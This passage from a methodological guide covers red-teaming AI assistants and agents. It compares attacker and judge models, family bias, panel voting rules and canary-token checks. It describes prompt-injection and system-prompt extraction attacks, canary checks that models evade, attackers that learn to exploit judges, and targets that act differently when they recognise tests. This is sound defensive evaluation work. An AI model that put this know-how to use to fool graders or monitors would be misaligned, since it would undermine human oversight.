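However, the best attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, was also a Gemini model, and it was itself one of the two targets. Its lead could come from capability, from attacking a model in its own family, or from both. Results against other families give some evidence for capability. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to break 7% of scenarios against Kimi K3, 7% against GLM-5.3 and 3% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while Argon failed on 5%, 1% and 1%. Argon is therefore the better attacker even against models outside its family, though the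 differences amount to a few scenarios per target.

Attackers from the same family also differed widely. Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate averaged 58% over seven targets, and Gemini 4 Argon's averaged 77%. A tester who chose a weak attacker because it came from a different family than the target could lose more than they would plausibly gain from its different habits.

The results probably understate the advantage of knowing the target's family. All the attackers in the table started with the same library of past successes, which Kurakin and colleagues had collected by attacking an older Gemini model. This gave attackers from other families some of the knowledge that a model from the target's family might have brought. The library helped a weaker attacker a great deal. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked itself, it broke 27% of scenarios with the library and 9% without it. Argon broke about 65%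 against the same target either way.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Another table in the same report gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a success rate of 89% when attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, not 83%. Figures such as 3.3% also can't come from one complete run of 100 scenarios, so it's unclear how many runs or scenarios they represent. Capability explains these results better than family does, but the evidence is too limited to rule out an effect of family.

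### Two auditors and three judges

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to the testing tool described earlier, used models from several developers as both auditors and judges. The auditors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the judges were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each auditor ran all 181 scenario descriptions once against each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. All three judges scored every transcript independently, giving each target 1,086 scores for each type of behaviour, which Anthropic averaged.

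Both auditors tested Claude and GPT targets in the same scenarios, so the design produces all four rates needed to calculate an own-family bonus. But Anthropic published the averages without separate results for each auditor or judge, so readers can't tell whether targets behaved worse with one auditor than with the other, or whether the judges disagreed about them.

An average can also hide a weakness that only one auditor found. If a behaviour scored 0.20 with Sonnet 4.5 and 0 with GPT-5.1, the average would be 0.10, the same as if both auditors had found a milder version of it.

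The judges' scores have a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both judges and targets, so each supplied a third of its own scores. Averaging reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. The next section discusses how best to combine judges.

Anthropic also ran the same auditors and judges on ten targets to test whether it could make the scenarios more realistic. An attacker can spoil a test by making it obvious, because a target that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in normal use. Anthropic rewrote the scenario descriptions and added a classifier that sent implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude targets said they were being tested. They also made several models less likely to take drastic actions nobody had asked for. The transcripts suggested that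 this was probably because some targets had missed the opportunities, which were now less obvious. So a drop in violations after a change of attacker doesn't always mean that the target resisted.

### The judge that guides the search

Many attackers retry until a judge marks an attempt as successful. That judge should not also give the final verdict, because the search finds the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses.

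This happens even if the attacker learns nothing from the feedback. Suppose that the target never breaks the rule and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless records. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in a scenario is 5% after five attempts and 78% after 150. A judge that looks accurate on single records can therefore make it appear that the attacker broke most scenarios when it broke none.

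The problem gets worse when the attacker can learn. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to attack other models, rewarding it whenever an attack succeeded. In early experiments, the rewards came from fixed detectors. The detector for malicious code only checked whether the answer contained code, and the attacker learned to ask for code that wasn't malicious. So an attacker can learn to pass even a fixed check without achieving the real goal.

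In the main experiments, a judge model gave the rewards, using a rubric for each goal. The judge was either Qwen3 8B or the target itself. Using the target generally worked better, and the attacker that did best in validation had trained against Gemma 3 12B with Gemma as the judge. This arrangement goes against the advice to avoid same-family judges, but the judge's biases matter much less when it only has to give the attacker useful feedback during the search and something else determines the final result.

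Padmakumar and colleagues used a larger Qwen model to grade attacks on the goals used in training. The trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.89% for the untrained attacker. For goals the attacker hadn't seen, they used fixed detectors, and the rates were 29.35% and 20.87%, respectively. The smaller gain may mean that the attacker's skill didn't transfer well to new goals, or that part of the larger gain came from satisfying judges. Because the goals and the grading method changed together, we can't tell which from these figures.

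The separation was also incomplete for the first set of goals. The final judge was a different model from the one that guided the training, but it used the same rubrics. If the attacker had learned to exploit a loophole in a rubric, both judges could reward the exploit. Testers should therefore write the final rubric separately, or use a fixed check that was not used in the search.

*AgentRedBench* used Haiku as both the search judge and the final judge. As a check, GPT-5.4 regraded 178 attempts from a run in which Haiku was attacker, target and judge. GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 of the 86 attempts that Haiku had marked as failures, and no harm in 3 of the 92 that Haiku had marked as full or partial successes. The paper reasonably concludes that self-preference hadn't inflated the attack success rate. But a judge that favours its own model as the target would lower the rate, and the regrading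 is consistent with that, because Haiku missed more violations than it wrongly flagged. The regrading is also consistent with Haiku being lenient towards all targets, which a sample with only one target can't rule out.

The final judge should see every attempt, not just the ones the search judge marked as successes. Otherwise it can remove false alarms but can't catch violations the search judge missed. Reviewing many attempts also gives the final judge many chances to make a mistake, so someone should confirm its positive verdicts before the testers count a scenario as broken.

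### When the attacker refuses

Attacker models are usually safety-trained themselves and sometimes decline to attack. In one control experiment, Qin and colleagues asked an attacker to argue that a question had no answer when the evidence clearly gave one. The attacker declined in 11 of 36 cases and gave the correct answer instead. The scoring rule counted those refusals as successful attacks. In most red-team tests, a refusal by the attacker would instead look like resistance by the target.

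Technical failures can do the same. In *AgentRedBench*, a length limit cut off the attacker's output in 75 runs against Gemini 3 Flash models, so no attack reached the targets. The developers fixed the limit and repeated the runs. They couldn't recover 14 failures against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper describes these as excluded from the total in one place and as counted as failed attacks in another. The published success rate of 32.1% matches the second description. Excluding the 14 failures would raise it to 34.3%.

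### A procedure for two or more attackers

The testers should start with the most capable attacker available, even if it comes from the target's own family, and then add the most capable one from another family. If the target has a guard trained on model-written attacks, one of the attackers should be unrelated to the models that wrote those attacks.

Every attacker gets the same scenarios, the same number of queries to the target, the same starting material and the same kind of feedback. Differences in the number of queries can outweigh the differences between attackers. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, raising the limit from 150 queries to 320 increased its success rate from 13% to 34%.

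The test software logs each refusal and technical failure separately from attacks that reached the target and failed. After the search, a judge or fixed check that was not used during the search grades all the records. The testers then report each attacker's results and the union, meaning every scenario that at least one attacker broke. The figures below are invented and cover 100 scenarios in the email test.

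| Attacker | Scenarios it refused | Scenarios broken | Broken by this attacker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's family | 4 | 22 | 6 |
| Another family | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Union | – | 26 | – |

If refusals count as failed attacks, the first attacker looks slightly better, succeeding in 22% of scenarios against 20% for the second. Leaving out refusals reverses the order, at 22.9% (22 of 96) against 23.5% (20 of 85). Neither calculation is always right, because attackers may refuse the most harmful scenarios, and the target model may be easier or harder to break in those than in the rest. Reporting the refusals lets readers see how much the comparison depends on them and which scenarios need a different attacker model or a person.

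The union of 26 is the best estimate of how many scenarios are breakable, but it is a lower bound, and it took twice the budget of either attacker alone. To check whether the other family added more than extra attempts, the testers can rerun the first attacker with a fresh budget. If the rerun brings the first attacker's total to 24, more attempts with it would have missed about two of the four scenarios the other family added. If the total reaches 26, the testers have no evidence that the other family helped.

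## Choosing and combining judges

Once the attacks have run, the testers can grade the stored records with any judges they choose, and as many as they can afford. They have four main options: one judge from outside the target's family, an outside judge plus a second that regrades a sample, a panel of judges from several families, or a panel that leaves out any judge from the target's family. The table compares these options for 10,000 records. The panels have three judges, one of which belongs to the target's family.

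| Set-up | Verdicts to pay for | Accuracy | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside judge | 10,000 | That of the one judge | Its severity, which affects every target |
| Outside judge, with a second on 10% | 11,000 | The same, plus an estimate of how often the judges disagree | The same, but large errors are easier to notice |
| Mixed panel | 30,000 | Usually above its average member, not always above its best | About a third of the relative's favouritism, if the panel averages its scores |
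| Panel without the relative | 20,000, plus shared records for estimating severity | That of two judges | Each target faces a different panel |

Verdicts on short texts cost little. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) paid $290.50 for 267,246 verdicts on product descriptions, about a tenth of a cent each. Agent records cost more to judge because they are much longer, but for many testers the main question will be whether extra judges add anything.

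### A second judge on a sample

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how models respond. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an outside judge to grade all 9,250 responses from five GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. To check these grades, a person labelled 185 responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, and GPT-4o regraded 250. Claude agreed well with the person, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86.

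Claude and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 95.2% of the 250 responses, but most responses were safe. One judge marked 21 as unsafe and the other 19, and they disagreed on 12, so they must have agreed on only 14 of the 26 that either judge marked. Their kappa of 0.67 is therefore a better measure of their agreement than the 95.2%.

The targets included GPT-4o itself and GPT-4o-mini, so 100 of the 250 responses came from the second judge's own family. The sample is too small to show whether this mattered. At that rate of disagreement, a comparison between the GPT targets and the others has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 900 responses from each group. A small sample can therefore show that a judge is badly wrong, but it can't detect a bias of a few points towards the judge's own family.

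### The trap in leaving out the relative

Suppose judges A, B and C come from three families and flag 16%, 20% and 24% of records when they grade identical behaviour. They grade three targets, one from each family, which all behave identically, and no judge favours the target from its own family. If all three judges grade every target, each target scores 20%. If judges grade only the targets from other families, the targets' scores differ.

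| Target's family | Remaining judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | B (20%) and C (24%) | 22% |
| B | A (16%) and C (24%) | 20% |
| C | A (16%) and B (20%) | 18% |

The target from family A now looks the most dangerous only because the most lenient judge didn't grade it. The rule was meant to remove bias, but it has created a four-point gap between identical targets.

Excluding a judge from scoring models from its own family can do more harm than keeping it. If a judge's flag rate differs from the average of a panel of n judges by s points, removing it shifts the panel's score for those models by s/(n − 1) points in the opposite direction. Keeping a judge that flags those models b points too rarely lowers their score by b/n points. With three judges, exclusion reduces the error only if b is more than 1.5 times the size of s. Judge A's flag rate is 4 points below average, so excluding it would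 help only if its favouritism exceeded 6 points. Most estimates of favouritism from safety tests are smaller than that.

One fix is to estimate each judge's severity from records that all the judges have graded. These records should come from targets unrelated to any of the judges, or favouritism will distort the estimate. In this example, A is 4 points below the panel average, B matches it and C is 4 points above it. Subtracting these differences from each judge's rates before averaging brings all three targets back to 20%.

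*DistressBench* used a version of this repair. Eleven of its 25 targets came from the same family as one of its three judges, so it rescored each of those targets without the related judge. It also removed each judge in turn from the scores of the 14 unrelated targets, to measure how much removing a judge changes a score by itself. Only a larger change in a related target's score would suggest favouritism. In the invented example, removing A raises the related target's score from 20% to 22%, but raises an unrelated target's score by the same amount, so there is no sign of favouritism.

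The developers found no advantage for any family on this test either, but leaving out judges from the target's own family still moved one target by five places in the ranking. They attribute this shift to the change of panel.

In *CoEval*, a tool for ranking models on custom tasks, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) left out judges from the same family as the model being scored, without adjusting for how harshly each judge scores. Scores shifted by at most 0.016 and no ranking changed. They take this as confirmation that their panel was robust to family bias, but it is weak evidence. In one ranking, the three models were at least 0.042 apart, so shifts of that size couldn't have changed the order. Each shift also combines the omitted judges' harshness with any favouritism, and the two can cancel out.

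### Adjusting severity at low rates

Subtracting percentage points works only if the targets have similar violation rates. A correction of 4 points makes no sense for a target that the judges flag 3% of the time. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids this problem by working with log-odds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to humans and models that rated summaries on a five-point scale:

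log(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the dimension − difficulty of the step from c to c + 1

For a single yes-or-no criterion, the model reduces to two terms, the record's tendency to draw flags and the judge's strictness, which add up to the log-odds of a flag. Applying this roughly to the rates above puts A's strictness 0.27 below B's and C's 0.23 above B's. If B flags 5% of another target's records, the model predicts 3.9% for A and 6.2% for C, so A and C each differ from B by about one percentage point instead of four.

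The basic model gives each judge the same severity for every target. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic when raters are biased towards some of the people or things they rate, as with family bias. The testers should therefore either fit the model only to ratings of unrelated targets or add a term for the judge's own family. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend treating poor fit as information about the raters, items or concept being measured. The testers have reason to suspect favouritism if a judge's ratings fit the model well except on records from the judge's own family.

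The testers can test an adjustment by estimating the judge's severity on a random half of the records and applying that estimate to the other half, as Sunkavalli did with essays. They need a new estimate whenever the judge's version changes.

A simpler fix is to judge all the targets with one panel that is unrelated to any of them. The panel's severity then affects every target in the same way, so the testers don't need to estimate it. This is the better choice if there are enough capable unrelated judges. If the targets cover all the families with good judges, the testers can use the same full panel for every target, as Anthropic did in *Petri 2.0*, and measure the favouritism that remains.

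### How many votes a panel is worth

Verga and colleagues proposed mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), where panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. They hoped that models with different training would make different mistakes and outvote one another's errors. This works less well the more often the judges are wrong about the same records.

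Suppose each judge's error has variance v. Averaging n judges with independent errors reduces the variance to v/n. If the errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance falls only to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent judges that would achieve the same variance is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of nine judges is equivalent to nine independent votes when the correlation between judges, r, is 0, and to one vote when r is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of votes approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.4, even a thousand judges are equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes.

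*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common label among 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. On two similar datasets and a set of paired answers, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes. A typical panel of five was worth 1.96 votes, so adding four more judges contributed only about 0.2.

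All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Some sentence pairs were ambiguous, which could make errors look more correlated than they are. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

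Scarinci and colleagues found much the same with 21 judge configurations. Seven models, each with three prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported claims. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The average was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But each family had only one model, so the 0.53 measures how similar one model's errors are under different prompts, not how similar the errors of two related models are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did include related models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta.

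| Three judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| One model with three prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| Different models from one family (*Nine Judges*) | 0.44 | 1.60 |
| Models from different families (*Nine Judges*) | 0.39 | 1.69 |
| Models from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 1.79 |

Using judges from three families instead of one model with three prompts adds about a third of a vote. Using three families instead of three related models adds only about a tenth of a vote, although that figure depends on two pairs of related models. The most similar pair in the panel of nine was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges that were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel. Error overlap on labelled records is again a better guide to choosing judges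 than the developer's name.

### Whether a panel beats its best judge

Effective votes measure how much judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the judges are, so three judges that guess at random count as three full votes. The panel of nine barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse than that member on the other three, by as much as 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy changed almost nothing, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

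Scarinci and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their full panel scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Among panels with three votes, those made up of three models averaged 91.8%, while those that used one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%.

Their labels favour the panel, however. For 89% of the products, the researchers accepted the original label because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel was automatically counted as right. An expert decided the other 1,416, and the panel was right on 786 (56%). A spot check suggested that about 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong, which would put the panel's true accuracy nearer 93%. The best judge's score would change too, so these results don't show whether the panel was better than the best judge.

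The stronger argument for a panel is that testers often don't know which judge is best. Apartsin and Aperstein compared four judges with reference scores on three tasks. The judges' correlations with those scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The average of all four judges reached 0.24, which was below the best judge but well above the worst one a tester could have picked.

They also tried weighting each judge by how well it agreed with the others, which needs no labels. When they added three deliberately broken judges, the plain average's correlation fell from 0.238 to 0.126, while the weighted average still reached 0.228. The method failed on a panel of four good judges and five that shared the same error, because those five formed the consensus. A panel dominated by one family has a similar weakness. Even Pombal and colleagues' five-family panel remained lenient towards GPT-5's code.

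### Majority, median, any flag or unanimous

In a safety test, the voting rule determines whether the panel misses violations or raises false alarms. Suppose three judges grade 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are real violations. Each judge misses 20% of violations and flags 5% of harmless attempts. The judges always give the same verdict on a random 34% of attempts and grade the rest independently, so their errors have a correlation of 0.34.

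| Rule | Violations missed | Harmless records flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 40 | 20.0% |
| Any judge flags | 15 | 89 | 27.4% |
| Majority flags | 27 | 17 | 19.0% |
| All judges flag | 78 | 14 | 13.6% |

The single judge's estimate matches the true rate of 20% only because its 40 misses and 40 false alarms cancel out. The majority rule reduces both kinds of error. The any-judge rule, which flags a record if at least one judge does, misses the fewest violations but more than doubles the false alarms. A rule requiring all three judges to agree misses 39% of the violations and produces barely fewer false alarms than the majority rule. Correlation between the judges' errors hurts the any-judge rule most, since it would have missed fewer than two violations if the errors had been independent.

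With yes-or-no verdicts and an odd number of judges, the median is the same as the majority. With scores, the median limits the effect of one extreme judge. If three judges rate the danger of a record at 2, 2 and 9 out of 10, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.3. Using the median helps if the third judge has misread the record, but it hides the violation if only the third judge noticed that the assistant had spelled out the door code.

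The rules also differ in how much a judge's favouritism towards related models affects the panel's verdict. In the email test, model A missed 20% of unrelated assistants' leaks and 40% of its own. Suppose it sits on a panel with two judges that each miss 20% of any assistant's leaks, and that all three judges' errors are independent.

| Rule | Panel's miss rate for unrelated assistants | Panel's miss rate for A's assistant |
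|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Majority flags | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| All judges flag | 48.8% | 61.6% |

The unanimous rule counts a violation only if all three judges flag it, so A can keep any violation by its own assistant from being counted. The any-judge rule avoids this as long as one of the other two judges flags the violation.

The rule for combining judges' verdicts can matter more than the choice of judge. When Claude and GPT-4o graded the same sample of responses for Zhou and colleagues, one judge marked 7.6% unsafe and the other 8.4%. Counting every response that either judge marked unsafe would give a rate of 10.4%, and counting only those that both marked unsafe would give 5.6%.

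The any-judge rule works best as a filter, with a person or a fixed check confirming each flag. The majority rule is better for reporting a rate when nobody will check the individual records. Agreement among all the judges is useful evidence, but not proof, since 9.1% of unanimous verdicts in the panel of nine were wrong. An expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts for Scarinci and colleagues and corrected none, but those verdicts had also matched the original labels, and a sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of about 3%.

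### One judge reviewing another

One judge can review another's reasoning instead of voting separately. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B answer multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen a particular option. A reviewer model from another family then read the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. They didn't tell the reviewer that the question might contain a cue. They used four kinds of cue, with 200 questions for each.

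| Reviewer | Accuracy when answering alone | Accuracy after reviewing Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Each figure is the average over the four cues. Qwen averaged 77.6% with no reviewer, so only GPT-4o clearly improved on that score. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and cue, although Wang and colleagues describe the benefit of review by another model family as consistent.

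Kimi was the most accurate model on its own but the least accurate reviewer. On questions with the cue about popular opinion, Qwen alone was right 83% of the time and Kimi alone 87.5%, but Kimi reviewing Qwen was right only 40% of the time. Kimi's review must therefore have changed a right answer to a wrong one on at least 43% of those questions. A drop that large could partly reflect how Kimi handled the reviewing instructions, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it did.

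The experiment provides little evidence on whether the reviewer should come from another family. In the only same-family pair, the small Qwen 2.5 7B answered first and the 72B model reviewed its answers. This pair averaged 80.7%, slightly below the pair with GPT-4o as reviewer and above those with the other four outside reviewers. But its first model was different from the one in the other pairs and much weaker, so the comparison can't fairly support either choice. A fair test would give the same Qwen 72B answers to a related and an unrelated reviewer.

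A better way to pick a reviewer is to test the pair of models together on labelled records. GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three of the cues, but GLM-5 was far better when the cue was the user's own opinion, at 89% against 64%. Wang and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a reviewer for each cue and the other half to test the choice. This raised accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o. When they instead chose by each model's accuracy when working alone and its distance from Qwen, they always got Kimi, and accuracy fell to 66.0%. Choosing by cue requires knowing which cue a question contains, which testers often won't know for a red-team record.

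Kimi and MiniMax, each judging alone, were both more accurate than any reviewer that had read Qwen's reasoning. Panel members should therefore grade each record without seeing one another's verdicts, which also keeps their errors more independent.

### A weaker outsider or a stronger relative

Sometimes the most accurate judge belongs to the target's family. Suppose an outside judge misses 25% of every target's violations and flags 8% of harmless records. A stronger judge misses 15% of violations by targets in its own family and 10% of violations by other targets, and it flags 3% of harmless records. Target X belongs to the stronger judge's family and target Y doesn't. Each target breaks the rule in 200 of 1,000 attempts.

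| | Weaker outsider | Stronger relative of X |
|---|---|---|
| X's violations missed | 50 | 30 |
| X's harmless records flagged | 64 | 24 |
| Reported rate for X | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Reported rate for Y | 21.4% | 20.4% |

The judge from X's own family is better at finding X's violations despite its bias towards that family, and remains better as long as its miss rate for the family is below the outside judge's miss rate. The outside judge is safer for comparing X with Y, because the same-family judge makes X look one point less dangerous than Y when the two are equally dangerous. X would have to break the rule in more than 21.2% of attempts before the same-family judge ranked it as more dangerous than Y.

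A judge from another model family may not be weaker. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges with human votes on 400 pairs of chat answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 69.5% of the time at about 15 times the price. That difference of six pairs is too small to show that Flash is the better judge, but Sonnet's higher price brought no measurable gain in agreement.

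The instructions made more difference than the choice between these two judges. For both results, the judges reasoned step by step, scored five criteria, and graded each pair in both orders. With a minimal prompt, Flash agreed with people 63.5% of the time and Claude 58.0%.

A judge from another model family can also be less accurate and no less biased, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was in *AGENTABSTAIN*. Testers can find out whether this applies to them by comparing both candidate judges' miss rates on labelled records from the target model.

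## Checks that need no judge: canary tokens and state checks

The search for the door code is a fixed check, a test in code that runs after the target has acted and always returns the same result for the same record. A fixed check has no family bias when it runs, because its calculation doesn't depend on which model produced the record.

A fixed check can still distort a comparison. Suppose two assistants each give the code away in 40 of 100 attempts, and the check searches for the exact digits. If the first assistant spells the code out in words in 2 of those cases and the second does so in 12, the check counts 38 leaks for the first and 28 for the second. The second looks ten percentage points safer only because it spells the code out more often.

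Fixed rules can miss many attacks that their author did not anticipate. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) generated fixed rules for detecting attacks in a system's logs. The first version looked for keywords and flagged none of 50 harmful prompts that had not been used to write the rules. After a rewrite, a live log-search system running the rules flagged 15 of those 50 prompts and 7 of 50 from a second collection. The second result is fairer because the failure on the first collection had prompted the rewrite.

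If a model from the target's family writes the check, it could reintroduce family bias by leaving out violations that its developer's training treats as harmless. This is a conjecture, but testers can guard against it with little effort by having a person or a model from another family review the list of cases.

Fixed checks also protect against attacks on the judge. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, tested agents on data containing hostile instructions, and used fixed checks because an attack that takes control of the agent might also take control of the model grading it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, demonstrated a similar problem with attacks that extracted an application's hidden instructions and also made a model-based scanner rate the attacks as harmless, even when the scanner ran on GPT-4o. Switching to a judge from another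 family wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

### Five things a program can check

| What the program checks | Case in the email test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A secret string | An invented door code in one stored email | The code appears in a message to an outside address |
| A web address | A link that the assistant must not open | The testers' server records a visit |
| A file | The list of approved recipients | The file's hash differs after the run |
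| A database record | A supplier's bank details | The stored account number changes |
| A tool call | The assistant's send function | A call has an outside address in the copy field |

The door code and the link are canary tokens, which are unique strings or addresses planted so that their appearance in the wrong place shows that something forbidden happened. Benchmark authors also use "canary" for a unique string they put in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. That string must stay the same in every copy, but a test token should change with every run. In *ContextLeak* (2025), a canary is a string planted among the private examples in a model's prompt to measure whether the model's answers reveal them.

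A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one character produces a completely different hash. The testing tool Promptfoo's documentation, *How to Red Team Coding Agents*, recommends recording the hashes of tests and policy files that a coding agent must not edit. A changed hash shows that the file was edited, but not who edited it. Reading a file doesn't change its hash, so testers need to put a token in the file to detect a leak of its contents.

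For database records, the program compares the stored data before and after the run. In *AgentDojo*, the functions that check user tasks receive both versions along with the agent's answer. The testers have to decide which changes are legitimate, since an assistant that does its job will also change the data.

Tool calls are easy to check in large numbers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send an unauthorised message. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant called its send function with the right recipient and content. At one level, the content had to include a profit forecast from another email, so a successful call also meant that the assistant had disclosed confidential information. The data also record which stages each attempt passed, so researchers can tell an attack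 that never reached the assistant from one that failed at the last step.

### Planting a token

The testers start by writing down what the assistant may do with the secret. For example, it may give the door code to the mailbox's owner, but not to anyone outside the company. A check that doesn't distinguish these cases will flag ordinary work.

A program then generates a new random code for each run, long enough that it is unlikely to turn up by accident. Suppose the assistant's outgoing messages in each run contain 20 unrelated numbers with as many digits as the code. With a four-digit code, the chance that one of them matches is about 20/10,000, or about two false alarms in 1,000 runs. With a six-digit code, the rate falls to about two in 100,000. Longer random strings would match by accident even less often, but they don't look like door codes and could reveal that the run is a test.

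The code should appear only where a violation would be needed to move it, in this case in one stored email. The attacker mustn't know the code in advance. Otherwise, the attacker could include it in a message, and an assistant that quoted the message in its reply would falsely set off the check. If there are several secrets, each needs its own code so that a leak can be traced to its source.

When the check finds a token, it records the message, the recipient and where the token appeared, so that someone can confirm the result quickly. Promptfoo advises running the verification outside the agent's workspace, and its tool marks a run as failed if the verification report is missing. That is sensible for a security test, but when testers calculate an attack success rate, a missing report is another technical failure to log separately.

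After each run, the test software restores the mailbox, files, database and server log to their original state. The canary token should still change each time, because a reset can fail and a model may learn a token that testers publish and reuse.

Finally, the testers test the check itself. They tell the assistant to send the code to an outside address, with no rule against it, and confirm that the check fires. They then confirm that it does not fire on a known clean run, preferably a difficult one in which the owner asks for the code and gets it. *AgentDojo* similarly runs the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this shows whether the agent can achieve the goal under the best conditions. If it can't, a low attack success rate is not evidence that it resists attacks.

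A checking script may need more than one round of testing. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote one for each task in *OpenAgentSafety*, a benchmark of agents using real tools. They often had to revise a script several times before it was reliable, because agents did unsafe things in ways the first version didn't cover.

### Leaks without the canary

Gakh and Bahsi also tested the canary checks in Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools that detect when an application reveals its system prompt (the hidden instructions from its developer). By default, both tools put a random string in front of the system prompt and search the application's answers for that string.

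The researchers built a document assistant on GPT-3.5 and collected 11,000 prompts that they had confirmed would make it reveal its instructions, 1,000 for each of 11 types of attack.

| Canary check | Leaks caught, depending on the type of attack |
|---|---|
| Vigil, default | 0% |
| Vigil, canary moved inside the system prompt | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, canary at the end with an explanation | 41–94% |

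The default checks failed because the model repeated its instructions but left out the canary string in front of them. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the string as part of its instructions, partly because the punctuation around Vigil's canary looked like code comment markers. Moving that canary between two sentences didn't help. In Rebuff, they added a line at the end of the prompt that called the canary a secret and told the model to include it only if someone asked for its instructions. The check then caught an average of 72% of leaks.

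The canary had to be part of what the model would repeat, and putting it in the middle of the text wasn't enough. The successful version changed both the position and the explanation, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the explanation probably mattered more. The explanation also made the check depend on the target following an extra instruction, and the check still missed 28% of leaks.

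The canary check had a low false alarm rate, at most 1.6% on 1,000 harmless prompts. Gakh and Bahsi don't report its rate separately, but 1.6% was the rate for their combined detector, which flagged every prompt that the canary check did.

Newer models than GPT-3.5 may copy a canary more faithfully, but testers can avoid the problem by using the secret itself as the token. If the token is a door code, an assistant can't repeat the code without repeating the token. For a longer secret, such as a contract, testers can use invented details as tokens, such as an account number, and put one in each important passage. Running the check on a few known leaks would also have exposed the fault in both tools before anyone relied on them.

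### Replacing a model's reading with a token

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source red-teaming framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. The framework uses different methods to test an agent's infrastructure, tools, behaviour and underlying model. To test behaviour, it uses an attacker model that talks to the agent and looks for four kinds of weakness.

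| Weakness | Evidence that confirms it | Yang and colleagues' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking data | A real secret in the reply | Objective |
| Misusing tools | Command output, file contents or a token from a test page | Objective |
| Obeying instructions hidden in content | A marker that the hidden text asked for | Semi-objective |
| Exceeding the user's authority | Another user's data or a privileged action | Subjective |

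The clearest example of a check replacing a judge is in the tests for tool misuse. The testers put a token on a web page they control, and the attacker tries to make the agent fetch the page. The framework confirms the weakness only if the token appears in the agent's reply, so no model has to judge from the conversation whether the agent fetched the page. An agent that fetched the page without repeating the token would pass, so also checking a server log of visits would make the test more complete.

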